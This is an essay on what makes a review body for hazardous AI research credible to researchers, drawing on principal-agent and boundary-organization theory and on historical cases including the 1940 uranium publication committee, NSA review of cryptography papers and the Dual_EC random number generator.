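# What makes a review body for hazardous AI research credible to researchers

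## What a review body does and what it means for researchers to trust one

A review body is a standing group that examines research, or researchers' claims, and advises on or decides whether and how the work can go ahead or be published. Universities have long had such groups for experiments on human subjects, and governments have set them up for work on dangerous microbes. Several proposals would extend the practice to hazardous AI research, meaning research whose experiments, findings, data or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could help cause serious harm.

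A team doing hazardous AI research might train a program to find exploitable flaws in widely used software, which would help attackers as well as defenders. Another might discover an easy way to strip the safety training out of any model with downloadable weights. Biologists might collect data on the genetic changes that make a virus spread more easily, so that a model can help design vaccines, but the same data would help someone design the virus. Some of the danger comes from the work itself, as when a program built to break into computers gets out of its test network. But much of it comes from what other people later do with a correct result. A risk that arises from the spread of true information is called an information hazard.

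### Where review can happen

Reviewers can examine hazardous AI research when a funder is deciding whether to pay for it, when the researchers are about to run the experiment, when they want to publish, and when they want to release data or weights. These stages differ in how much the reviewers know and how much they can still prevent. A funder can stop a project before anyone has spent a year on it, but has only a plan to judge, and a company that pays for its own research never has to apply. Just before the experiment, reviewers can set conditions, such as using a smaller model or a machine with no outside connection, and an employer can enforce them.

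Pre-publication review means checking a paper for possible harm before it appears. Under the proposals for a committee on AI papers, reviewers would work at this stage. They would have real results to judge, but the only decision left would be whether to publish the whole paper, everything except the method, or nothing. By then the authors have also finished the work, their careers may depend on it, and they can post the paper on their own website the same day. Releasing data or weights needs a separate decision, because a paper is sometimes harmless without its model and because nobody can recall a file once strangers have copied it.

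### What the researcher knows and the reviewer does not

Reviewers learn nearly everything they know about a project from the researcher seeking approval. The researcher has run the model, has seen which experiments failed, and has a fair idea of how much work it would take to make the result harmful, while the committee has only a description. Researchers who distrust the committee can leave worrying details out of that description, send the paper to a venue that doesn't review for hazards, or take a job with an employer the committee doesn't oversee. They aren't necessarily being dishonest, since a researcher can sincerely decide that a project falls outside the rules.

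Researchers trust a review body, in the sense that matters for review, when they are ready to submit their work, disclose it fully and accept rulings they dislike. A good opinion of the body is not enough. Researchers may also be ready to do only some of these things, as when an author submits every paper on time but describes each one as blandly as possible. A committee that has never refused anyone cannot know how researchers would respond to a refusal.

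Economists and political scientists use principal–agent theory to describe situations in which one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, and can reward or punish the agent for the result. *Principal–agent theory and research policy* (Braun and Guston, 2003) applies the theory to government funding of science. The government has money but lacks the skill to do the research, so the researchers it funds usually know more about the work than it does. This leads to adverse selection, in which the principal cannot tell which candidate is best suited to the task, and moral hazard, in which it cannot tell whether the chosen candidate is doing the task properly. A review body faces similar problems. It may be unable to tell from a two-page summary which of forty projects is the dangerous one, and it cannot see whether a team that promised to keep its model off the internet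 has done so.

Braun and Guston also describe a simple game devised by the science-policy scholar van der Meulen. A funder chooses whether to trust or to monitor, and a scientist chooses whether to comply. No pair of choices is stable. If the funder trusts, the scientist can gain by cutting corners, which gives the funder a reason to monitor. Monitoring makes the scientist comply, but monitoring a compliant scientist wastes money, so the funder goes back to trusting. Van der Meulen's solution is a long relationship, in which both sides expect to meet again and can settle into cooperation. This favours a standing body over a committee convened for one alarming paper. It also suggests that a laboratory with twenty submissions a year will behave better towards the reviewers than an author who expects to meet them once.

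Braun and Guston think the literature often neglects the possibility that the principal, here the review body, may cheat too. Reviewers can promise an answer in two weeks and take six months, or let an unpublished idea reach a competitor. A researcher deciding whether to be candid has to guess how the committee will behave, and the committee has the same uncertainty about the researcher.

### Boundary work and boundary objects

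Whom should a review body answer to if both researchers and the public it acts for must trust it? The most developed answer comes from the sociology of science, and starts from the observation that scientists and officials constantly argue about where science ends.

In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) coined the term "boundary work" for scientists' efforts to attribute selected characteristics to science in order to distinguish it from something else. One of his three cases resembles hazardous AI research about as closely as a case from 1982 could. In August of that year, the US Department of Defense blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at a meeting of optical engineers in San Diego. The papers were unclassified, but some concerned technology for laser communication, and Soviet scientists were attending. A month later, a National Academy of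 Sciences panel with members from science, industry and government reported on whether open publication was strengthening the Soviet military. It concluded that open scientific communication accounted for very little of the leakage, and that the great majority of such communication should stay free of government restraint.

Gieryn examined how the panel reached its conclusion. It described the work of university laboratories as basic research, far removed from weapons, to keep the government out of them. It described the same work as the foundation of American technology, including military technology, to remind legislators why they should pay for it. The panel thus distinguished sharply between basic and applied science in one argument and blurred the distinction in the other. Gieryn does not accuse it of bad faith, since science is both pure and applied. But if he is right, a review body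 cannot settle what falls under its authority by consulting a definition of hazardous research. AI researchers will call a result basic research, security officials will call it a capability, and both descriptions may be accurate.

People who disagree to this extent can still work together. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) examines how they did so at the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley between 1907 and 1939. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence for theories about how the environment limits the range of a species. His specimens came from amateur naturalists who liked camping and conservation, and from farmers and trappers who wanted money. Grinnell gave the collectors a strict procedure for preserving and labelling animals, but didn't try to change their reasons for collecting.

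Star and Griesemer call the things that passed between these groups boundary objects, which are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way but sturdy enough for all to recognize as the same thing. They found four types. A repository, such as the museum's collection, lets people borrow what they need without agreeing on a purpose. An ideal type, such as the concept of a species, is vague enough for everyone to use. Coincident boundaries are shared outlines with different contents. For example, the amateurs filled the outline of California with trails and campsites, while the biologists filled it with ecological zones. The fourth type is the standardized form, such as the sheet a collector completed for each animal.

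A review body's submission form would belong to the last type. The researcher fills it in as a description of an experiment, a security specialist reads it to find what could go wrong, and an editor files it as proof that someone reviewed the experiment. All three can use the form without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Grinnell's experience also bears on how long the form should be. He needed precise records, but overly elaborate instructions would have interfered with catching the animals, and his collectors were free to stop collecting.

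### Two principals

David Guston, a political scientist, took the next step and asked what kind of organization could keep such arrangements going. Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000), in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, set out his three criteria for a boundary organization, a body that works between science and another community and is accountable to both:

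1. It gives people the opportunity, and sometimes the incentive, to create and use boundary objects and "standardized packages". The latter are firmer arrangements that change how both sides work, such as a model contract for joint research between government scientists and private firms.
2. People from both sides of the boundary take part, along with professionals who mediate between them.
3. It stands between the two communities, with a distinct line of accountability to each.

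Most of the argument rests on the third criterion, which returns to principals and agents. A boundary organization is an agent with two principals, each of which supplies something it needs. Suppose a review body depends on AI researchers for submissions and reviewers, and on a public agency for money and authority. If it favours the researchers too much, the agency can withdraw its support, and if it favours the agency too much, the researchers stop sending papers. It can last only by being useful to both. In Guston's image, the organization "does not slide down either slope because it is tethered to both". The dispute over where science ends therefore goes on inside the review body, in negotiations over particular cases, while its standing outside remains steady.

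The workshop's cases include the Health Effects Institute, which the US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry jointly fund to study air pollution. Another, simpler case is that of county extension agents on the American High Plains, who carry research on irrigation and crops from the state university to farmers and bring farmers' questions back. The university employs the agent, but an elected county committee helps set the agent's priorities and can recommend hiring or firing. An agent would therefore be in trouble with the committee for ignoring the farmers and with the university for ignoring the science.

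Guston's other example is the Office of Technology Assessment, which analysed technical questions for the US Congress under a governing board of Democrats and Republicans. He credits this double accountability for its reputation for neutrality. In 1995 a new Republican Congress abolished the office, mainly, by his account, for the sake of fiscal discipline. Having two principals had kept its analysis neutral but had not protected its budget, which the majority controlled. It seems that two principals make a body stable only if neither can close it alone.

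The balance also has to be maintained. According to Braun and Guston, scientists captured research councils, which distribute public money for science, for a period after the Second World War, and political interests increasingly did so later.

### Salience, technical credibility and legitimacy

Accountability to two sides explains how a review body might survive, but not whether anyone will act on what it produces. The standard account of that comes from a study of environmental science. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) compared efforts to put research to use in four fields: groundwater on the Great Plains, El Niño forecasts in the Pacific and southern Africa, crop breeding, and fisheries in the North Atlantic. It concluded that the people who are meant to use information must see it as salient, credible and legitimate.

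Salience is how relevant the information is to its user's decision. Credibility, in the narrow sense used here, is the judgment that the findings are scientifically sound. "Technical credibility" is a safer name for it, since a committee can be credible in many other ways. Legitimacy is the judgment that the process is fair and considers the views of those affected. Audiences can differ in their judgments of all three. State officials in the Great Plains trusted an aquifer survey because the state's best geologists had done it and peers had reviewed it, but local landowners distrusted it because the geologists did not know the local conditions.

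Cash and colleagues claim that information must reach a threshold on each of the three attributes, with several audiences at once, and that a surplus of one does not make up for a shortage of another. For example, the Global Biodiversity Assessment was intended for the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, but they largely ignored it because it addressed questions in which they had little interest. Before the cod stocks off Newfoundland collapsed, the official assessments included catch figures from the offshore fleet but had no means of including the falling catches of inshore fishermen. The inshore fishermen objected to the numbers, and even more to a procedure that counted only their rivals' catches. By this standard, a ruling on AI research fails if security agencies are satisfied with it but researchers find it uninteresting or insulting, however good the analysis behind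 it.

Cash and colleagues say that the thresholds exist and change over time, but not where they lie. With enough ingenuity, one can therefore explain any failure afterwards by a threshold that somebody missed. This makes the claim more useful as a list of ways to fail than as a prediction.

Their more practical point is that strengthening one attribute can damage another. If a committee for AI research brings in intelligence officials so that its rulings address real threats, its salience rises, but researchers begin to suspect that politics has influenced the science. If it admits only specialists to keep the science clean, it loses contact with the editors and funders who must use its rulings, and everyone outside has grounds to call it a closed club. If it adds seats for the public to be fairer, the discussion may wander from the question an editor urgently needs to settle.

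The damage can be avoided. In south-west Nebraska, farmers and state managers chose the questions for a computer model of the aquifer, such as what would happen if pumping were capped, while scientists kept control of the modelling and its peer review. A district water manager and the county extension agent mediated between them. Cash and colleagues report that all parties accepted the model. A review body could divide the work in a similar way, with outsiders saying which harms worry them and specialists judging how much closer a given paper brings those harms.

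### Objections to the theory

Clark Miller, a political scientist who contributed to the workshop of Guston and colleagues, thought the theory was wrong to assume two fairly uniform communities, science and politics, with a gap between them. He had studied the scientific advisory body of the UN climate convention, whose delegates were meant to give expert advice but behaved more like a legislative subcommittee. They asked other groups for advice, passed judgment on it, and decided which institution should handle which question. Much of this work was both scientific and political. To count a country's greenhouse gas emissions, for example, someone has to decide what is worth counting as well as how to count it. Miller proposed studying this work directly and called it hybrid management. He added that the theory makes such bodies look weak, always seeking the approval of both communities, when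 they can have a good deal of power over both.

Miller's criticism fits AI fairly well. A rule that a model is hazardous above a certain score on a certain test is a hybrid in his sense, because it combines a measurement with a view about how much risk is too much. AI also involves more than two communities. University researchers, company laboratories, developers who release their model weights openly, security officials and the people an accident would harm want different things from a review body, and an academic and a company scientist may well disagree about openness more sharply than either does with a regulator.

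Guston's side conceded some ground in its reply. *Toward a General Theory of Boundary Work* (Clark, Tomich and colleagues, 2010), which Guston co-wrote, replaces the single boundary with six kinds of boundary work, each needing its own arrangements. The kinds differ in how many sources the knowledge comes from and whether it is used for general understanding, a decision by one user, or bargaining among several. Advising one journal editor on one paper would be decision support. A ruling that rival companies and two governments all mean to use would become part of a negotiation, and each party would ask whose experts wrote it. This scheme answers the objection about numbers, but does less to answer Miller's deeper point that facts and values are already mixed when they arrive.

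The evidence on boundary organizations is also limited. Guston and colleagues describe their workshop as a "plausibility probe", not a formal test, and they chose cases that already looked like boundary organizations. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence consists of single case studies from a few countries in Europe and North America. Their own study covers a wider range of places but examines a research partnership that had won an award for its science. *Building university-based boundary organisations that facilitate impacts on environmental policy and practice* (2018) adds that institutions seldom evaluate such ventures and rarely publish the results when they do. Parker (2014), in *On Being All Things to All People*, reports that boundary organizations have a positive effect on the use of knowledge, but does so in a conference abstract without figures. The best support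 comes from two comparisons by Cash and colleagues. One is between Nebraska and water districts in Texas that had no such go-betweens and no usable models, and the other is between Pacific islands with a forecasting centre and southern Africa without one. These comparisons include failures, but they cover only a handful of places, which differ in many other ways.

Guston counts a boundary organization as successful if it pleases both its principals. This standard has a more serious gap when applied to a review body, because it leaves out the people a hazardous project might injure, who are not principals. A committee could meet the standard for years by approving nearly everything to please researchers and producing certificates to please a funder.

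### Four properties and what they support

Researchers and outsiders can rarely check a review body's judgments. Cash and colleagues note that such people assess credibility "by proxy", looking at whether interests could have biased the process, who took part, and whether the organization has been right before. They judge legitimacy by who was included, who was left out, and who made that choice. These proxies correspond closely to four properties of a review body.

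Independence means that the people who fund a review body, appoint its members or come before it do not influence its rulings. Expertise means that the reviewers can judge the work at the level of those who did it. Representation concerns which communities have seats or a vote, and who chose their representatives. The track record is the visible history of the body's rulings, including refusals, errors and corrections.

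| Property | What an outsider can check | Attributes it supports | What it can damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independence | Who pays, appoints and dismisses the reviewers | Technical credibility, legitimacy | Salience, if reviewers lose touch with current work |
| Expertise | The reviewers' own research | Technical credibility, salience | Legitimacy, if they all come from one small circle |
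| Representation | Seats, votes and the method of selection | Legitimacy, salience | Technical credibility, if the seats look political |
| Track record | Published rulings and later corrections | Technical credibility, legitimacy | Secrecy, if an account of a refusal points to the hazard |

None of the four ensures salience on its own, because salience depends heavily on timing. Even an expert, independent and representative committee doesn't help an author if it answers after the conference deadline.

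Independence and expertise conflict more than the other requirements do. Gieryn recounts a dispute in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh over phrenology, the doctrine that the shape of the skull reveals character. The philosopher William Hamilton challenged the phrenologist George Combe to name one practical anatomist who would stake his reputation on it. Combe answered that anatomists could not judge fairly, since most had already expressed their contempt. Combe was wrong about phrenology, but his objection had some merit, because people who know enough to assess a piece of research have usually taken a side in the field. In AI, many of them also work for the laboratory that did the research or for a competitor.

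### What an approval is worth

Track record deserves some arithmetic, because it is easy to overrate an approval. Imagine a lenient body that approves 98% of safe projects and 90% of hazardous ones, and a strict body that approves 95% of safe projects and 20% of hazardous ones. The weight of an approval as evidence of safety is its likelihood ratio, the chance of approval for a safe project divided by the chance for a hazardous one:

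- lenient body: 0.98 / 0.90 ≈ 1.1
- strict body: 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75

An outsider multiplies the prior odds of safety by this number. If 100 projects in 1,000 are hazardous, the prior odds of safety are 9 to 1 and the chance of hazard is 10%. Approval by the lenient body raises the odds to 9.8 to 1 and lowers the chance of hazard to 9.3%, so the outsider learns almost nothing. Approval by the strict body raises the odds to about 43 to 1 and lowers the chance of hazard to 2.3%.

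The strict body refuses 45 of the 900 safe projects and the lenient body refuses 18, so strictness gives 27 more teams a fair grievance. Some of them will go elsewhere, and so will some researchers with hazardous projects. The strict body approves 20 hazardous projects and the lenient body approves 90. On these figures, the strict body would lose its advantage only if seven in eight hazardous projects bypassed it and went ahead anyway. Poor disclosure is a much greater threat. If researchers describe hazardous work so blandly that reviewers cannot tell it from safe work, it will get the same 95% approval rate, and the likelihood ratio will drop to 1.

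Outsiders see at most the share of all projects that a body approves, not its separate rates for safe and hazardous projects. The lenient body approves 97% of all projects. But a very discriminating body, one that approves 99% of safe projects and 20% of hazardous ones, would also approve 97% if only 2% of the field's projects were hazardous. To tell the two apart, an outsider needs to know what the reviewers refused and why, and which approved projects later turned out badly.

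## Vetting uranium and cryptography papers

In June 1940 a committee of American scientists began to read papers on uranium before journals printed them. The committee had no legal power, but within weeks it had stopped nearly all American publication on nuclear fission. Forty years later the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, asked cryptographers to send it their papers, which was also voluntary. Some did and some refused, and the agency threatened to resort to the law.

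### Szilard's appeal for silence

The physicists had also turned down the first request, which came from Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who had worried about nuclear weapons since 1933. He had realized that if a neutron could break up an atom and release two more neutrons, each of those could break up another atom, and the resulting chain reaction might power a bomb. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes a cool response. The leading British physicists thought the reaction unworkable, and they were right about the versions Szilard then had in mind. He had also patented his ideas because he had no other way to control their use, and his colleagues suspected him of wanting money.

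In January 1939 physicists learned that neutrons split uranium. Szilard, now in New York without a job, urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi at Columbia University. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on the same problem. By his own account in *The Intellectual Migration*, he proposed that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if fission turned out to release neutrons. He said a cable might follow. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, saying that he was studying fission but not mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French announced in *Nature* that fission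 releases neutrons.

The serious attempt began at the end of that month, after German troops had occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi still disliked the idea but agreed to abide by the majority, and the Columbia group asked the *Physical Review* to hold its papers. Victor Weisskopf, another refugee physicist, cabled a plan to a friend in Joliot's team. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what and when, but the journals would not print them until it was clear that publication would do no harm. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would circulate the manuscripts among themselves.

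The plan gathered support quickly. Two leading British physicists backed it, and a group in Washington promised to withhold its future papers. John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, also joined. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through his office, so he could put anyone else who showed an interest in touch with the group. Niels Bohr doubted that fission would yield a bomb or that anyone could hide important results from military experts, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait.

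Joliot refused in early April. His team said in a cable that this was because the American press had already reported the key result. The press report was wrong, because a news service had confused a harmless effect seen in Washington with the neutrons that mattered. Smyth (1945), in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's account of the bomb project, blames a letter in the *Physical Review* instead. Weart, who had Joliot's papers and his collaborators' recollections, found several other motives. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. His team expected nuclear power long before any bomb, and feared losing its funding if rivals published first. They also could not believe that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Weart thinks they might have found the plan more plausible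 if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

Only the first of these motives was an objection to secrecy itself. The others were concerns about credit, money and whether competitors would keep their word, which a better arrangement might have addressed.

On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. George Thomson decided to warn the British government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two chemists wrote to the war office.

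### The committee Gregory Breit ran

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. In February 1940 Szilard finished calculations suggesting that a reactor would work. He submitted them to the *Physical Review* with a letter asking its editor, Tate, not to print them until Szilard telegraphed (Szilard, 1940). He also persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. He recognized that this was a lot to ask of someone who had not yet made a name, and proposed a fund to compensate young physicists for not publishing. The government offered no money or rules, and at a meeting in April an admiral suggested that the scientists get together and censor themselves.

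Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was in a position to organize this. He had just joined the National Academy of Sciences and sat in a division of its National Research Council, where he proposed a committee to control publication. According to Smyth, the resulting Reference Committee, led by the mathematician Luther Eisenhart, covered all fields of possible military interest, and its first subcommittee dealt with uranium. Breit chaired that subcommittee, whose five other members included Harold Urey and George Pegram of Columbia and Szilard's friend Eugene Wigner.

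The procedure was simple:

1. A journal editor who was unsure about a paper sent a copy to Breit, either directly or through Eisenhart.
2. Breit usually mailed it to every member of the subcommittee for comment.
3. He told the editor whether to print it.
4. If the answer was no, the paper went only to a limited number of people working on the subject.

Breit had written to the editors on his own initiative, and they agreed. By the middle of 1941, 237 journals were cooperating with the parent committee, according to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*. According to that history, journals agreed to submit every paper on uranium, whereas Smyth writes that they referred only doubtful cases. In both accounts the editors controlled publication. Individual authors did not have to be persuaded, because any who disagreed had almost nowhere in America to publish.

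Breit dealt with priority much as Weisskopf's cable had suggested. He told editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of their authors' public spirit. Smyth repeated the hope in 1945. According to APS News (2024), Tate received a letter in April 1946 from the physicist Richard Tolman, with a statement that the army now wished to release useful scientific information where security allowed. The papers the *Physical Review* printed that year included one that Louis Turner of Princeton had submitted in May 1940. It carried its original date and a note that he had withheld it voluntarily.

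The reviewers were indisputably expert, but they were chosen informally. In Weart's interview *Gregory Breit* (1975), Breit recalled that he relied on people he trusted, without official clearance. Szilard had devised most of the scheme, but prejudice against him kept him out of it. Breit also had great difficulty over Hans Bethe, a German-born physicist whom someone in a high position thought unreliable. The reviewers also had conflicts of interest. Pegram and Urey worked at the same university as the leading American fission group, and as members they could read everyone else's unpublished results. Neither Smyth nor Weart mentions a complaint about this.

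Smyth praises American scientists for their "complete cooperation", but he adds that most physicists soon joined war work, which reduced the flow of papers to almost nothing. So after the first year or so, sensitive research stayed unpublished mostly because of the secrecy rules of the physicists' employers.

The withheld results were worth keeping secret. Turner had proposed that uranium in a reactor would turn into a new element, later called plutonium, which he expected to be fissionable. Without realizing it, he had described the easiest route to a bomb. Fermi and Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite could be used to build a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this quiet, but Pegram persuaded him to. German scientists measured the same quantity, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart suggests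 that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The historian Mark Walker has since argued that German officials knew purer graphite might work and rejected it as too expensive, in which case Fermi's silence mattered less.

One important result was published just as the committee was forming. On 15 June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had observed the first step of the process Turner predicted but had not connected their work with fission. An arrangement that relies on someone having doubts about a paper will miss cases like this, even when the authors are honest. The protests that followed publication, some of them from Britain, helped Breit's cause.

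A committee that withholds a field's papers can also alert attentive readers to the field's importance. The Academy and the Research Council announced "voluntary censorship" publicly, and TIME reported that the *Physical Review* had shrunk to one issue a month. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the army, noticed that articles on nuclear topics had vanished from foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one. Ptak, a bookseller who blogs about the history of science, quotes Igor Golovin, a colleague of the Soviet project's director, as saying that Americans' failure to respond to Flerov's own discovery of spontaneous fission had helped convince the Soviets. The missing papers were only part of the evidence, since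 Soviet intelligence had other sources.

### The NSA and the academic cryptographers

Governments did most cryptography until the 1970s, when banks and other businesses began to need it and academics started developing new methods. The academics' greatest advance was public-key cryptography, which allows two people to communicate secretly without first exchanging a secret key. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, writes that the NSA worried foreign governments might adopt codes it could not break, or learn that their existing ones were weak. It also worried that published theory might expose American codes, some of which ran on equipment dating from soon after the Second World War. But businesses needed strong encryption to protect their data, so too much secrecy could also harm national security.

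The NSA's early dealings with academic cryptographers went badly. In 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers from his home address, warning that a symposium might break arms export law. The meeting went ahead, but professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that university lawyers would defend the speakers. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, said that Meyer had acted on his own. The next spring the Patent Office forbade George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, to disclose an encryption device he had invented, and he faced two years in prison if he did. The office gave no reason, end date or route of appeal, and lifted the order that June after a public outcry.

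Grants caused another dispute. The National Science Foundation, which funds much American academic research, had agreed to show cryptography proposals to the NSA but kept the right to ignore unexplained objections. In 1980 Inman wrote that publishing the likely results of two projects, by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, would seriously damage national security. The foundation funded Adleman anyway, but required him to submit any results that might need classification and to wait up to sixty days for a decision. MIT, where Rivest worked, objected to this wording because it did not want to be bound to submit papers. It already sent all its cryptography papers to the NSA voluntarily, at the same time as it sent them to other experts.

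At Inman's request, the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members were the NSA's general counsel, university administrators, and mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by their professional societies. According to Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, the NSA first proposed making it a crime to publish certain work without a licence. The group rejected this because its members, none of whom had sought a security clearance, could not assess how much secrecy was needed, and because they expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system.

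The study group recommended a trial of a review process, which Denning (1981) presented to computer scientists at large in *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group*. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA and to a journal at the same time. The agency would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes or delays it wanted. A dissatisfied author could appeal to a panel of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Authors and publishers would remain free to ignore the result.

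The appeal panel's makeup favored the NSA. If the agency's two appointees sided with it, an author would need the votes of all three other members. Executive branch officials, rather than researchers, would appoint all five members. The panel might have ruled fairly, but a cryptographer who already distrusted the government had little reason to expect it to.

Davida, a member of the group, wrote a dissent opposing any restraint. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge useful in real code systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would be a first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary.

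According to Wallerstein, the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the scheme by 1982. It raised concerns about two and settled both to everyone's satisfaction. Pierce still says the system failed, and repeats a judgment that the researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. Both accounts may be accurate. The field produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 was a substantial share, but a few institutions such as MIT could have supplied most of them. It is unclear from the figures who stayed away. Pierce mentions one scientist who turned down a federal grant for fear of NSA control.

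The NSA was also dissatisfied, worrying that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, particularly since journals were reviewing manuscripts at the same time. Pierce reports that it responded to widespread non-cooperation by threatening to enforce restrictive laws. The Justice Department had already advised in 1978 that using the arms-export rules to stop cryptographers from publishing was unconstitutional. Davida therefore had good reason to fear compulsion, though Congress never passed the law he feared. In 1989 the programmer John Gilmore distributed a paper on ciphers that the NSA had asked Xerox not to publish. MDWiki's *George Davida* quotes Davida's comment to the *New York Times* that the agency had "bullied the academic community".

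### Why the physicists complied and the cryptographers divided

The war explains much of physicists' willingness to accept Breit's procedure. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. But other voluntary schemes, which Pierce reviews, suggest that war alone was not enough to make self-censorship work. American newspapers agreed to censor themselves in the First World War, and the information came out in publications that had not joined. In the Second World War, a censorship office issued a narrow code listing the types of military information to withhold, and compliance was generally good.

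Other things besides the war had changed for physicists between April 1939 and June 1940. France had fallen, which removed the competitor most likely to publish first. The request now came from a member of the National Academy rather than an unemployed refugee. It went to editors, who could commit a whole journal, and Breit could promise eventual credit. Because these changes came so close together, nobody can say how much each contributed.

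Breit's reviewers also shared the authors' goal of keeping Germany from getting a bomb. In cryptography, an unbreakable code was a success for its inventor but a problem for the NSA, so the most expert reviewer in the country was also an interested party. Physicists could see for themselves why a paper on plutonium was dangerous, but the NSA's reasons were often classified, and cryptographers had to trust the agency's judgment.

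Delayed credit was also worth more to the physicists than to the cryptographers, because the physicists expected the war to end. The NSA was designing codes for use until 2030, and a young mathematician could not wait fifty years for recognition. Cryptographers had also heard about prosecution and prison before anyone invited them to cooperate. Scientists of their generation were not hostile to restraint on principle. Biologists had agreed to limit their own experiments at the Asilomar meeting of 1975, but they had made the proposal themselves.

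Wallerstein doubted that the NSA scheme would transfer easily to other fields. Cryptography then had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together. It produced few dangerous papers, and a single agency understood them. AI research lacks these advantages, except perhaps that only a small share of its papers are dangerous.

### Dual_EC and the loss of trust in NIST

Cryptographers do send their work to a public body, but mostly to find out whether it is secure. In 1987 Congress made the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, responsible for security standards for unclassified government computers, and told it to draw on the NSA's expertise. Companies around the world also follow these standards.

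NIST and the NSA signed an agreement, which Abernathy (1992) published in *The NSA Papers* with the NSA's answers to his questions. Three officials from each agency would review new security techniques before NIST disclosed them. Disputes could go as high as the President, and nothing would proceed until they were resolved. The NSA could therefore halt a standard until the President ruled, which is close to a veto, though the NSA insisted it had none. NIST's director testified in 1992 that he had never sent a dispute to the White House, so either the agencies had agreed on everything or NIST had given way.

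The NSA also told Abernathy that it had never weakened NIST's encryption or signature standards, and that weakening codes meant for the government would put its professional integrity at risk. Cryptographers had some grounds to believe this. Around 1990, academics discovered a powerful new method of attack and found that the 1970s encryption standard resisted it surprisingly well. The standard's designers at IBM had known of the method and kept it secret at the NSA's request.

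In 2006 NIST published a standard containing four random number generators, which supply the unpredictable numbers that software turns into encryption keys. One of them, Dual_EC, came from the NSA. It uses two fixed, public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them and hence for multiplying a point by a whole number. Multiplying is easy, but working backwards from the product to the number is infeasible. The generator holds a secret number s and repeats two steps:

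- It computes sQ and outputs most of that point's x-coordinate.
- It computes sP and keeps that point's x-coordinate as the next value of s.

Suppose that whoever chose the points also knew a number d for which P = dQ. Then

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.

An eavesdropper who knows d can therefore turn an output into the generator's next secret number and predict everything that follows, while the numbers look nearly random to everyone else. The output leaves out 16 bits of the x-coordinate, but that leaves only 2^16, or 65,536, possibilities to try.

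Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in a short conference talk in 2007. They did not accuse anyone of knowing d, and could not have proved it. NIST kept Dual_EC in the standard. In 2004, John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, had asked a member of the drafting group where Q came from, and was told that the NSA had rejected the idea of generating it in a way others could check.

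In September 2013 the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and *ProPublica* reported, from documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and standards. The *Times* identified Dual_EC as one of those standards. NIST denied deliberately weakening any standard, but within days advised people to stop using the generator. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million under a contract that made Dual_EC the default in one of RSA's products. RSA denied knowingly weakening the product. In 2015 Juniper Networks found unauthorized code in its firewalls, and researchers worked out that an intruder had exploited the weakness in Dual_EC by replacing the point Q with another.

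Distrust spread to work that was probably sound. In 2013 NIST was about to standardize Keccak, the winner of a public contest for a new hash function, which condenses a file into a short fingerprint. NIST proposed lowering one security setting to make it faster. Keccak's designers thought the change was reasonable, but many cryptographers now suspected anything NIST altered, and the agency restored the original setting.

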